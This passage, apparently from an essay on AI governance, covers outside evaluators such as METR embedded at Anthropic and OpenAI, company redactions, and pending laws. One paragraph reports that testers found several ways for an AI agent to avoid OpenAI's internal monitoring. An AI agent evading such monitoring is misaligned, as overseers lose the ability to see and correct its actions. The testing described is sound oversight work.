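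Both sides' positions in this dispute depend on who leads them. A later president could rescind NSPM-11, a later secretary could lift the designation, and a later chief executive of Anthropic could accept the terms that Amodei refused.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently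 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Earlier work suggests that outside testing can reveal whether people are carrying out a commitment. Two researchers from the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it used internally. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

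The companies still control some of what the public sees. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern may be justified, but competition can therefore limit outside checks as well as the commitments they examine.

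Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to be in the bank, the AI evaluators have access only because the company agreed to it. A new chief executive, or the present one under pressure from rivals, could decline to renew that access or narrow what the evaluators may study. The company would find it hard to do this secretly, since the evaluators could tell the public that they had lost access.

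Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these requirements with a separate document, so it can still rewrite its voluntary policy. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law, companies could no longer send the evaluators away, but a new administration could leave their posts empty.
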